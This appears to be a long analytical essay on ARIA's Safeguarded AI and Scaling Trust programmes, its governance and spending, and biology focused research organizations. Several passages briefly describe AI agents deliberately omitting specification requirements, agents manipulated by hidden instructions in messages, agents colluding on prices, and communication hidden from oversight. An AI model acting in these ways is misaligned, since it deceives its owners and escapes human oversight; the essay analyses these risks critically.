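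Just as an ordinary database can reject an entry that breaks a rule, such as a negative age, this one could reject a theorem without a valid proof. Agents could therefore build on any theorem already stored in it. The system could add a new fact without rechecking everything. Each agent would work on its own copy and share its changes later, and the database would keep a record of failed attempts. If two agents' changes clashed, the software would identify the requirement they had broken, whereas ordinary version-control software shows only which lines of text differ.

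Some systems, including power grids controlled by neural networks, are too complicated for a conventional proof. For these, the database would store certificates, such as the danger scores in the battery example, next to the models they certify. It would also give agents the counterexamples from failed certificates.

TA1.1's theorists still have to define the languages that all this depends on. ARIA's highest ambition for them is a single framework that can describe software, physical processes and uncertainty, while letting specialists use the modelling languages they already know. ARIA compares this to the relational model, a 1970 theory of databases that led to SQL, which programmers now use to query most business databases.

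Agents would produce proofs faster than people could read them. The checker verifies the proofs, so people would not need to read them, but they would have to review the specifications and assumptions much more carefully. TA1.3 is meant to help by looking for edge cases and hidden assumptions and flagging important decisions. The thesis acknowledges that the benefits of AI agents depend on how aligned and reliable they are. An agent helping to write a specification could accidentally or deliberately leave out a requirement, and the checker would then correctly accept a proof of the incomplete specification.

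### Eight-week sprints

The cybersecurity call opened in May 2026 with £20 million for three to six "blue teams" and one independent red team. Each blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a software component. The red team can watch this work throughout, and then has a week to try to break the component. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The short cycle lets the programme raise its targets as AI improves.

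Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires but now often use the internet. Suppose a blue team builds a firewall for a water company's pumps. The specification is that only commands with a valid digital signature from the control room can reach a pump. AI agents write the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof.

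In the seventh week, the red team records a genuine command to open a valve and sends it again the next day. The signature is still valid, so the firewall lets the command through. The proof was correct, but the specification did not forbid repeated commands. The next version requires the firewall to accept each command only once.

This arrangement addresses a weakness of formal verification. However, the test lasts one week, compared with the six weeks the red team had in HACMS. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of security unless AI tools make the attackers much faster, which ARIA is counting on.

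Computing takes up much of the budget. ARIA expected each blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint on average. About eight sprints fit between September 2026, when the first projects were due to start, and the end of November 2027. That comes to as much as £1.6 million, around half of a typical award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

ARIA funded more than it had planned, giving £22 million to eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. It also kept the call open for more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off, with decisions due by 30 November. ARIA has not yet set dates for the next round and may fund nobody in a given round. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that started in February 2027 would have time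 for only about five sprints.

### First results

The cybersecurity teams were due to finish their first sprint in late October 2026, so it is too early to judge them. The older projects have had longer, and in April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, published a paper on how to combine proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole. Their paper is an example of the collaboration ARIA wanted from its theorists.

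ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including the one on the "core representation" underlying the programme, and at least 11 as active. "Closed" could mean that a project finished on schedule or that ARIA ended it, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the programme manages its researchers. The page still lists the single definition of the languages, which the theorists were supposed to write together, as an intended output.

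The software is at an early stage too. The second thesis lists CatColab, a Topos Institute program for building formal models collaboratively, among the works that "motivate, ground, or extend" its ideas. The list includes work by ARIA's teams and by others, so CatColab's inclusion does not show that the programme funded it.

Among the application teams, ARIA has said most about SAILS, a project on drug supply chains led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described, and chose the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. HASH is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, and few academic projects would have begun with 80 interviews. But ARIA has not yet reported any measured improvement in costs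 or deliveries. Such results would have come from the second phase of TA3.

### Did the forecast hold up?

ARIA cancelled TA2 because it expected general AI models to learn the necessary skills without its help. This forecast has held up well for proofs about software. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which ARIA cites in its cybersecurity call, off-the-shelf models could write code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Ammann describes in SoTA Letters how, early in 2026, the team behind the proof checker Lean used a general-purpose model with no special training in proving theorems to rewrite the compression library zlib. They then proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original.

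The strongest evidence came 11 months after Dalrymple's interview. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A specialized £18 million institution would have had trouble keeping up with this work.

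TA2 was also supposed to help with world models and train controllers for physical systems, and proofs about software provide little evidence about either. Even the zlib result depends heavily on its specification. A program that left every file uncompressed would satisfy the same theorem, and the theorem does not cover corrupt files crafted by an attacker.

Anthropic's result also raises a difficulty for the new plan. According to its own thesis, an ARIA programme should pursue something unlikely to happen without the agency. If AI companies are already verifying widely used software, public money should go to work they are likely to neglect, which could include proofs about hardware, independent attacks on verified systems, and the slow work of persuading a water company to install those systems. ARIA's call covers all of these, but its eight projects will have to show that they are doing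 more than a company would have done anyway.

### Judging the redirection

Supporters of the ARPA model could fairly cite the end of TA2 as an example of the model's strengths. One conversation and one call were enough to stop an £18 million competition. By acting before it had chosen a team, ARIA avoided a loss like Elliott's at DARPA, where a language model replaced years of work. An ordinary panel could also have rejected all the applicants, as Dalrymple expected to do himself, but it could not have moved the money to another part of the programme or changed the programme's purpose.

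The agency deserves as much credit as the program manager. Dalrymple recognized that the plan was out of date, but it did not occur to him that he could stop the competition until the chief technology officer suggested it. In Azoulay and colleagues' terms, this is evidence for organizational flexibility more than for a manager's individual discretion.

The case against ARIA starts with its forecasts. The original thesis dates from early 2024, and within about two years ARIA had given up its expectations about the speed of AI progress, the release of dangerous models and the prospects for international agreement. Nobody forecasts AI reliably, and revising a plan is better than defending it, but Dalrymple said that models had been exceeding his expectations for 12 months, and ARIA advertised the £18 million competition about halfway through that period. If ARIA had tested the programme's assumptions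 before opening the call, as go/no-go milestones test a project, it might have saved applicants several months.

Some of the losses fell on applicants. ARIA's first-phase funding covered some of the work of preparing bids, but not the time researchers spent planning an institution that was never created. The TA3 teams lost a chance to turn their models into working systems. If an agency often changes course, good applicants may also become reluctant to prepare long proposals. ARIA's later cybersecurity call limited blue teams' proposals to five pages, so applicants lose much less work if a bid comes to nothing.

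A more serious objection is that the programme has moved away from controlling powerful AI. The gatekeeper was supposed to restrict what an AI system could do, and TA2 was supposed to keep most of its methods secret. The new tools are open source, and Dalrymple wants AI companies to use them to train their next models. He argues in the ARIA interview that a proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary tests, because a model must show that its code works in every case and can't just learn to pass the tests. Training models this way could make AI-written software more trustworthy, but it could also help companies build more capable models, which nothing obliges them to put behind a gatekeeper.

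If alignment means making an AI pursue what people would endorse, most of the new work is cybersecurity rather than alignment. Protecting a water system from an AI-assisted attack is valuable, but it does not change what the attacker's AI pursues. The projects on containing AI agents are an exception, because a verified barrier could limit what a misaligned agent can reach.

On the evidence so far, cancelling TA2 was the right decision, but dropping TA3's second phase is harder to defend. Better AI would also have made it easier to model supply chains and electricity grids, and the nine teams had already done much of the preparation. ARIA replies that feedback comes faster in software and that the threat there is more urgent. Both points are reasonable for a programme that ends in 2027, but the agency gave up its best opportunity to test whether guaranteed safety works outside a computer.

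The short time left also makes transition more pressing. ARIA says it is still unresolved who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027, write their documentation and set standards for them. The tools will need a body like the foundation that looks after seL4, and potential users may hesitate to adopt them until they know who is responsible.

### What became of TA1.4

TA1.4, the part of the programme concerned with whose preferences a specification should reflect, survived all these changes. The second thesis still describes it as one of four parts of TA1, and gives its researchers three problems. The first is to find ways for people to deliberate about acceptable risks, and ways to combine their preferences when these are only partly known. The second is to work out how a regulator could trust a company's proof without seeing the company's secrets. The third is to consider which institutions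 could keep the users of these tools accountable. If the researchers succeed, specifications would come close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

TA1.4's budget is small for its ambition. The original call, now closed, offered only about 6% of the programme's money. ARIA moved TA2's £18 million to TA1 as a whole, but the thesis gives no separate figure for TA1.4.

Most of the cases that needed TA1.4 are also gone. Hospital patients and residents who wanted lower bills had competing interests in the town's battery, but almost everyone wants a firewall to keep attackers out. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA looks to a network of security experts and infrastructure operators for help with specifications, which makes sense for technical details.

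Security still involves choices that operators should not make alone. A firewall that blocks every doubtful command might stop an attack, but it might also stop an engineer from restoring power in an emergency. A system that contains AI agents might work better if it recorded everything people typed to them, but those people would have less privacy. The social choice theorists and lawyers in TA1.4 could help with these choices if the blue teams asked them to.

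ARIA has left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. Unless it funds projects in which people's interests clearly conflict, the researchers who study how to choose a specification and those who prove that a system meets it may finish the programme without ever working on the same system.

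## Scaling Trust and ARIA's record as an agency

Alex Obadia directs Scaling Trust, a newer ARIA programme in the same opportunity space as Safeguarded AI, with a budget of nearly £50 million. It concerns AI agents that act for different people and must make deals with one another. Safeguarded AI asked its theorists to agree on one set of mathematical languages, but Obadia's teams can use whatever methods they like because ARIA plans to compare the results in a competition where rivals will try to cheat the teams' agents.

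### Two agents and a van

Suppose a bakery wants to buy a used electric van from a florist, and each business leaves the deal to an AI agent. The bakery will pay up to £9,000 and the florist will accept £8,000 or more, so both would gain from a sale. But an agent that reveals its limit too early gives most of the gain to the other side. The bakery also wants evidence of the battery's condition, which its agent could calculate from the van's trip records, but the florist does not want to share them because they show where customers live.

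Brokers, lawyers and inspectors solve such problems in large deals, but they cost too much for a small one. In ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme thesis, Obadia and Nicola Greco want agents to do this work in seconds. They divide it into four steps:

1. **Requirements.** The agent turns its owner's vague wishes into a security policy. The bakery's might be to pay no more than £9,000, keep that figure secret and reject a badly worn battery.
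2. **Negotiation.** The agents combine their two policies into one. They might agree that the bakery's agent can use the trip records to calculate the battery's wear, but can keep only the answer.
3. **Security reasoning.** The agents choose or design a protocol. They can begin by imagining a perfectly honest broker who hears both price limits and, if they overlap, sets a price halfway between them, here £8,500. They then replace the broker with cryptography that does the same calculation without showing either limit to anyone.
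4. **Reporting.** Each agent gives its owner evidence of what it agreed and how.

Once the bakery knows the price, it can work out the florist's limit, but by then the deal is binding. A more serious problem is that cryptography keeps the limits secret but doesn't ensure that the agents enter them honestly. If the bakery's agent entered £8,200 instead of £9,000, the price would fall to £8,100. If the florist's agent also misstated its limit and entered £8,600, there would be no sale, even though both businesses wanted one. Economists study how to design rules that reward honesty.

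Machine learning adds another weakness, because the florist's agent might persuade the bakery's agent to reveal its limit, or hide an instruction to do so in an ordinary message. Physical measurements are also a weakness, because a digital signature can show that nobody altered a battery reading after the sensor produced it, but not that the sensor was in the right van. Obadia and Greco therefore want to fund research on physical evidence that is hard to fake.

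Agents could do the secret calculation on secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that outsiders cannot easily inspect. This is practical now but offers weaker guarantees than advanced cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware would probably be good enough for a van.

Obadia and Greco leave it to the AI industry to make agents capable and align them with their owners. They argue that work on coordination can start even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is partly right, since a protocol that cannot release more than £9,000 limits the damage such an agent can do. But turning an owner's wishes into a policy is itself an alignment problem, and ARIA expected to concentrate on negotiation and security reasoning instead.

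The programme could also create a new danger, because agents that can make secret, binding agreements could use them to fix prices or act together against people. The thesis lists collusion as a risk. It also lists communication hidden from oversight as an ability that gives agents an advantage over people, though anyone worried about misaligned AI would count that ability as a risk.

### The Arena

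Scaling Trust's shared test is the Arena. In Obadia and Greco's design, every agent gets a task and a security policy and is scored separately on each. An agent that refused every offer for the van would keep its secrets but fail at its task, while one that announced its limit might complete the sale quickly but would fail on security. Red teams would enter agents whose only aim is to make others break their policies. ARIA would also consider an agent's costs and how well it performs across different challenges.

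These scores might not detect collusion. Two agents that secretly fixed prices could complete their tasks and obey their owners' policies while harming everyone else in the market. The Arena would need a separate measure of harm to outsiders.

ARIA has since made the plan more ambitious. According to its *Scaling Trust* web page, the Arena will be a physical space in Britain where AI agents run organizations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA. Innovate UK Business Connect listed the call for a partner as offering up to £10 million over up to three years, about a fifth of the programme's budget. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

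A shared test suits work between disciplines because nobody has to decide in advance whose methods are best. A cryptographer's agent and an economist's agent can face the same opponents. However, teams may learn to win the game without making agents safer outside it, as Martin Marietta met DARPA's benchmarks for the Autonomous Land Vehicle as written but not their intent. Live opponents are harder to game than fixed benchmarks, and ARIA can change the challenges every quarter.

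### The first teams

ARIA names seven projects in its first group of tool-builders. Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is building an agent that reasons about security, and Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge leads a centre for cryptographic infrastructure with Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation. Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, is working on ways to embed watermarks in robots' movements. The company Matta will supply manufacturing data. Two more teams are working on theory, including AI models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

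Samuele Marro's project, Dovetail, is the closest to the economic problem in the van sale. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier exploratory project in which he and two colleagues studied whether agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts. But economics has had a smaller place in the programme since February 2026, when ARIA revised the thesis and removed game theory as a main pillar of the research.

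More teams can still join through grants that ARIA awards every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect lists these grants as £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. Obadia can therefore fill gaps as they appear, but he has to choose the early teams without results from the Arena, which is still unfinished.

The programme has therefore not yet shown that its agents can make secure deals. Its clearest effect so far is on another funder, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, which names the thesis as one of three papers that inspired its own call for research on the risks of interacting AI agents. That is useful influence for a document first published in November 2025. It is evidence that Obadia chose a timely problem, but it does not show that ARIA can solve it.

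### Where ARIA's money goes

ARIA has grown quickly. Scaling Trust is one of 15 programmes the agency had approved by March 2026, eight of them in the previous 12 months (ARIA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, 2026).

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7 million | £152.3 million |
| Research and development | £16.5 million | £128.5 million |
| Staff | £6.4 million | £10.4 million |
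| Other operating costs | £7.7 million | £13.3 million |
| New funding agreements | £295 million | £221 million |
| Active agreements at the end of the year | £295.0 million | £514.1 million |

Spending rose fivefold while the value of new agreements fell by a quarter, probably because teams were starting work that ARIA had agreed to fund a year earlier. The value of active agreements rose by almost exactly the value of the new ones. This suggests that few large agreements had ended, whether because the work was complete or ARIA had stopped it.

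ARIA spent £31.7 million less than its authorized limit. It says it does not try to spend the full amount, because directors expand, change or stop projects as results arrive. This policy is sensible for a funder that wants its managers to cancel weak work, since a manager who must spend the whole budget has little reason to cancel anything.

Universities received 38.3% of the research money ARIA awarded in 2025–26, non-profits 28.5%, companies 21.4% and public-sector organizations 11.5%. More than half the money went to organizations other than universities, as one would expect from an agency that funds engineering as well as academic research.

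The regional distribution is much less even. London received 31.5% and the East of England, which includes Cambridge, received 27.6%. The West Midlands received 1.0% and the North East 0.7%. Gur told MPs in 2025 that directors were touring the country to find more applicants. But only three of the eight new programmes met ARIA's target for geographical diversity at the design stage, and ARIA calls the shortfalls marginal.

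In the same year, ARIA began evaluating every programme annually to help decide where to invest. It also set benchmarks for projects so that staff can see which are falling behind. The only figure it gives for this work is that staff responded to 96% of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days. Prompt replies help researchers but do not show whether the programmes are succeeding. Outsiders would learn much more if ARIA published the annual evaluations, including the unfavourable ones.

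### A programme that depends on one person

Collective Flourishing, another of ARIA's opportunity spaces, aims to help communities and institutions think through complicated decisions together. Its director, Nicole Wheeler, was designing a first programme that would combine computer models and forecasts with better ways for groups to deliberate. Gur told MPs that a new director, Nicole, had tested her ideas on 20 or 30 AI agents standing in for experts before holding a workshop with real scientists.

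ARIA paused the programme when Wheeler went on extended leave, because ARIA makes a single director responsible for finding the problem and designing the response. A university department or grant panel would usually carry on without one member.

Changes of director did little visible harm at ARPA-E or in Safeguarded AI, but the programmes there already had funded teams. A programme that is still taking shape is more vulnerable to such a change. Another director might have turned Collective Flourishing into a different programme, so the pause may have been the best way to preserve Wheeler's ideas. Appointing two directors from the start would cost more but reduce the risk of disruption when one leaves.

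The delay matters for alignment because deliberation is one of the things missing from work on the specification problem. Safeguarded AI has a small budget for research on how the public might decide which risks are acceptable, and Collective Flourishing could have provided more funding for related work.

### Secrecy and independence

ARIA is exempt from the freedom-of-information law that requires most British public bodies to release documents on request. Gur, its founding chief executive, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) hearing that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret". He pointed out that ARIA publishes its programme theses early and invites anyone to criticize them.

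ARIA must follow separate rules on environmental information, and it publishes its responses to requests under them, according to a July 2025 reply to a House of Lords question. The public therefore has a stronger right to documents about ARIA's climate research than to those about its AI programmes. ARIA has voluntarily published a good deal about Safeguarded AI, but someone who wants to know why a theory project closed cannot use freedom-of-information law to find out.

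ARIA also has unusual freedom to spend. The government approved one business case for the whole agency, so ARIA can draw money without seeking approval for each programme. Kit Malthouse, an MP on the committee, asked repeatedly how much detail ARIA had to give before receiving a payment. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair at the time, said that officials discussed its finances but did not approve individual investments. He added that the board accepted the risk of a programme failing completely, but not financial risk.

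This freedom is a reasonable consequence of the ARPA model. If civil servants had to approve every investment, they would replace the program manager's judgment with their own. But the freedom makes public scrutiny after the decision more important, and the exemption weakens that scrutiny.

### The geoengineering dispute

ARIA's most controversial programme studies ways to cool the climate artificially. ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technology, accuses the agency of funding solar geoengineering experiments in defiance of international moratoria and norms.

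Gur told MPs that false information about the programme had spread widely and that nothing in it would release toxic chemicals into the environment. ARIA published the project proposals and contracts so people could check. It also created an oversight committee of independent international experts, who reviewed every proposal ARIA intended to fund. The experts can see all the project information and make their concerns public at any time without ARIA's permission.

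Allison Gardner, an MP, asked whether the committee could also stop a project. Gur said it could not, because decisions by committee would reduce the variety of research ARIA could support. Clifford thought the controversy had been a useful early test, because ministers had defended ARIA's independence.

ETC Group questions whether Britain should fund such experiments at all when other countries may oppose them, and Gur's answer on toxic chemicals does not settle that. His argument against a veto is stronger for scientific disagreements than for risks to the public. A program manager who backs an unpopular battery that fails loses the agency's money, but when a manager misjudges an experiment that affects people outside the program, they bear some of the harm without having agreed to it. A funder could let managers overrule experts on technical merit but give an independent body a veto over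 a narrow list of public risks. The same division would suit alignment research that tests dangerous AI capabilities.

### American partners and an American job

ARIA pays organizations it calls Activation Partners to help researchers build prototypes, start companies and find investors. At a Lords committee hearing on 8 September 2026, the former science minister Paul Drayson asked why most of them were based in the United States. He feared they would become "acquisition partners" that helped foreign investors benefit from British discoveries.

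Fisher, who succeeded Gur in February 2026, replied that the partners had to set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from. ARIA says in its accounts that it does not put money into its partners' venture funds.

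These conditions control where ARIA's money goes, but Drayson was asking who would eventually own the companies. Fisher said keeping them in Britain was not ARIA's responsibility alone. That is fair, but ARIA could still track and publish where its companies and patents end up.

Clifford's departure raised a different question about American influence. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at the AI company Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA. In August they agreed safeguards, including that he would take no part in decisions that could benefit the company. The Anthropic role became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

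Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out this timeline in his reply to Onwurah. He let Clifford stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor, on condition that ARIA made no partnership with Anthropic in that time and reported to the department every two weeks. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA had no part in the decision to let Clifford hold both jobs, and that its chair should not have a conflict that impedes the agency.

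Neither letter alleges that ARIA had made a decision in Anthropic's favour. But the original safeguards would have been awkward to apply, because much of ARIA's portfolio involves AI and Safeguarded AI now relies on general AI models developed by companies such as Anthropic. A chair who stepped aside whenever a decision might benefit the company could have missed some of the board's most important discussions.

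MPs had raised a related problem a year earlier, when Malthouse asked what would stop a Programme Director from leaving to join an organization they had funded. Gur said that ARIA was still developing a policy. Program managers are useful because they know the researchers and companies in their field, so a funder should expect conflicts like these and settle its rules before it hires the managers.

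### What three years can show

Clifford had worried that ARIA's eight directors might produce only four programmes, but by September 2025, in the agency's third year, all eight had launched one and none had left. The agency could also end work quickly. Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them.

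ARIA also seems able to connect people, as DARPA did. A non-profit developing ultrasound treatments for the brain used ARIA's list of potential partners to find a neurosurgeon it had never met. ARIA then funded them to run a clinical trial for people with severe depression. This is Gur's account of one success, but it is specific enough for others to check.

Some other early measures are weaker. Fisher says a team developing equipment for the Arctic built a battery prototype in three months when ordinary funding might have taken up to four years, but nobody can check the four-year estimate. One Activation Partner has helped start 26 companies, which have together raised more than £7.5 million, an average of about £290,000 each. That shows investors were willing to make small early investments. ARPA-E's start-ups were no more likely than similar firms to survive, so ARIA should wait before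 counting new companies as lasting results.

It is far too early to say whether ARIA has produced a breakthrough. Gur gave MPs the example of mRNA technology, which DARPA supported about a decade before the pandemic made it valuable. Fisher told the Lords that "Aria still has to prove its existence", although she believes the agency is on track to match DARPA's success.

ARIA's leaders have also set tests that would be hard to fail. Asked about failures among the first directors, Gur said the only real failure would be to notice a problem and not act. Clifford said each programme should be important enough to justify the whole agency if it alone succeeded. Clifford's test is a good way to choose ambitious projects, but it lets supporters excuse almost any number of failures while they wait for one success.

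Clifford also offered a more useful test: ARIA has failed if nobody else wants to support a programme's work after three to five years. Gardner objected that such short terms would leave researchers searching for money just as their work got going. Gur replied that ARIA could fund a second or third programme in the same area. That reply is in tension with Clifford's test, so ARIA should say in advance when continued dependence on its money would count as failure.

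ARIA could also evaluate how well its directors choose projects long before it can judge their breakthroughs. Gur described a director choosing a young researcher's idea over a proposal that an outside reviewer had strongly recommended because of the applicant's record. If ARIA keeps its reviewers' assessments, researchers could compare the projects directors chose with those reviewers preferred, as Goldstein and Kearney did for ARPA-E. Outsiders cannot obtain this evidence through freedom-of-information law, so ARIA would have to release it voluntarily.

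## Focused research organizations in biology

A focused research organization (FRO) hires its own full-time team to build one product, whereas DARPA and ARIA fund work by people employed elsewhere.

Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques, Andrew Payne and others developed the idea of focused research organizations (FROs) at MIT, mainly with neuroscience in mind, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Rodriques ended his 2019 PhD thesis by calling for a structure he later described to MIT as "like a company, but nonprofit and dedicated to science". Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found similar gaps. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs in four years, for about $1 billion in total.

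### Which projects need a FRO

The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) describes a FRO project as too big for one academic lab, too complex for a loose collaboration of several labs, and not profitable enough for a start-up or a company's research department.

EvE Bio, for example, is an FRO that is mapping which approved drugs act on which human proteins. A university lab could study one drug in depth and publish the result, but it would struggle to justify spending years repeating the same test on thousands of combinations, most of which would show nothing publishable. Several labs could share the work, but their results would be comparable only if they all ran the test in the same way, and nobody would have the authority to make them do so. A drug company could impose one method, but would have good reason to keep the data to itself.

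Rodriques and Marblestone blame the same academic and commercial incentives that Wu describes. Because DARPA contracts its research out to universities and companies, they expect a single team to work together better than outside groups coordinated by a program manager. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle offers some support for this, since the work went better once researchers and engineers were in one institution. A DARPA-style program could also end by creating a FRO, which would combine the two models.

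The US government had occasionally built similar bodies, such as five quantum research centres that each received $25 million a year, but creating one usually required an act of Congress. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted Congress to approve a single budget that officials could use to launch FROs in any field. They suggested that a program manager should choose the projects, not a committee of reviewers.

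Most research does not need a FRO. In *Team Science needs Teamwork*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists interview with both men, Marblestone rules out any project that an existing institution could do with more money. He also rules out proposals to explore a general area or form a collaboration, because a FRO has to build something specific.

### From bottleneck to closing date

In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that designs and launches FROs. It started as an initiative of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) describe what they have learned from running Convergent Research.

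Convergent begins by looking for a bottleneck, a missing tool that would help many research projects at once. Its staff interview scientists, hold workshops and commission roadmaps to find these tools, and they estimate that there are 100 to 200. Convergent's model is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, which made possible a great deal of research that the technology's developers had not foreseen.

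Scientists rarely plan projects on this scale because nobody offers to fund them. When Convergent and ARIA invited proposals for FROs in ARIA's opportunity spaces, they received nearly 100 applications. Five teams then spent six months developing their ideas in a residency that ARIA paid for.

The next step is a plan covering what the team will build, why it would be far better than existing tools and how other people would come to use it. The founders then hire 10 to 30 full-time staff, including engineers and managers with industry experience. Convergent looks for projects that need $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. The range in the 2020 proposal was $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. Rodriques now treats five years as a guideline and thinks a project should have three or seven years if it needs them.

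Convergent at first copied DARPA's milestones and set numerical targets years in advance, but research did not keep to the schedule. FROs now have a fixed long-term goal, a few go/no-go points that test the project's premise, and short-term goals that the team revises several times a year. A quarterly goal can be as modest as "rerun sample set 57". This arrangement suits research better, but a team that can revise its targets will seldom miss them, so outsiders learn little from hearing that a FRO is on schedule.

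Convergent also sits on the FROs' boards, deals with their funders and can push for a new strategy or new leaders. It therefore does part of a program manager's job, and the founders are less independent than the comparison with a start-up suggests.

A FRO starts planning for its end when it launches. Marblestone and colleagues sort the possible permanent homes for a FRO's work by web domain: ".org" for a lasting foundation, ".gov" for a public service and ".com" for a company. A FRO can also release its data and close, or hand its methods to a larger project. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted funders to renew a FRO only if the extension would achieve as much as the original investment.

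Each of these endings requires a working prototype and somebody who wants the tool. Each FRO recruits an "impact committee" of experts who introduce the FRO to possible users. This partly addresses Paschkewitz and Patt's complaint that ARPA-style bodies neglect the spread of inventions, although introductions don't guarantee adoption.

### E11 Bio and the wiring of the brain

E11 Bio is trying to cut the cost of mapping the connections between brain cells by a factor of 100. The usual method is to slice brain tissue very thinly, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and have software trace every nerve fibre from one slice to the next. The fibres are tightly packed and look alike. The software sometimes loses one at a damaged spot or joins two from different cells, and people must find and correct the mistakes.

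E11 combines three techniques, the first of which is expansion microscopy. A light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, and many nerve fibres are thinner than that. Researchers therefore soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue evenly apart. If the tissue grows to five times its original length, a fibre 100 nanometres wide becomes 500 nanometres wide, which an ordinary microscope can resolve. The tissue's volume also grows to 125 times the original, so there is much more to photograph.

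The second technique, protein barcoding, makes neighbouring cells look different. Each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins, which researchers stain in different colours. With 10 marker proteins, there are 1,023 possible combinations, or barcodes, not counting a neuron that produces none. If all were equally common, a fibre surrounded by 50 others would have about a 5% chance of sharing its barcode with at least one of them. With 20 proteins, there would be more than a million barcodes, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 21,000. Real neurons produce some combinations more often than others, so matches would be more common than this calculation implies.

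Machine learning then uses both shape and colour to trace the fibres. If a fibre disappears at a tear in the tissue and three fibres emerge on the other side, the software can look for the one with the same barcode. It can also flag places where the barcode changes along what was traced as a single fibre. Most of the potential saving comes from checking barcodes, which could replace much of the human proofreading.

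By autumn 2025 E11 had developed methods that combine all three techniques. Marblestone said in his interview with the Federation of American Scientists that they "could help" make maps of entire mammalian brains affordable, but neither he nor his co-authors gave a measured cost for mapping a given volume of brain. The hundredfold reduction is still a target. If E11 gets close to it, a natural next step would be to hand the methods to a large brain-mapping project, one of the outcomes Convergent plans for.

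### Parallel Squared and the 27-fold gain

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. It aims to make protein measurements in single cells more accurate and 100 times cheaper. A cell's DNA contains instructions for making proteins, but researchers have to measure the proteins themselves to know how much of each one the cell contains.

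Researchers usually identify and measure proteins with a mass spectrometer. They first cut the proteins into short pieces called peptides. These pass through a thin column that releases them at different times, and the machine weighs them and their fragments as they emerge. Software works out which proteins the pieces came from and how much of each there was. One run can measure thousands of proteins, so the main bottleneck is the number of samples. A biologist may want to compare thousands of cells, and running them one at a time would occupy an expensive machine for months.

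PTI's answer is multiplexing, which means measuring several samples in one run. Researchers can label each sample's peptides with a tag of a slightly different weight and then mix the samples. The same peptide then shows up at a slightly different weight for each sample. They can also feed samples into the machine at staggered times and use software to separate the overlapping signals. Used together, nine tags and three starting times would allow 27 samples per run.

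Supporters of FROs often cite a 27-fold improvement by PTI, but have described it in three ways. In their field notes, Marblestone and colleagues report that PTI had increased multiplexing more than 27-fold while improving quality. Two months later, Marblestone called it a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance". By July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, by its chief executive, Daniel Correa, described it as a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics.

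These claims are not equivalent. Suppose a sample costs $10 to prepare and $90 to run through the machine. Running 27 samples together cuts the machine cost to $3.33 each, but preparation still costs $10, so the total falls from $100 to $13.33, a 7.5-fold saving. If preparation cost only $1 of the original $100, the saving would be about 21-fold. It would reach 27-fold only if preparation and tags were free and a multiplexed run cost no more than an ordinary one.

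The best-supported version is therefore the first, that PTI can run about 27 times as many samples in parallel. That is a substantial technical result for a small organization, but it does not show how much laboratories save, and even a true 27-fold saving would be only about a quarter of PTI's target. Correa used the strongest version to argue for spending $1.5 billion of public money on similar organizations.

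### What the portfolio shows

The other biology FROs have also produced useful things that fall well short of their final goals. Marblestone and colleagues list these four.

| FRO | Goal | Main results by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts how to grow a microbe from its genome; a tool for recording laboratory techniques |
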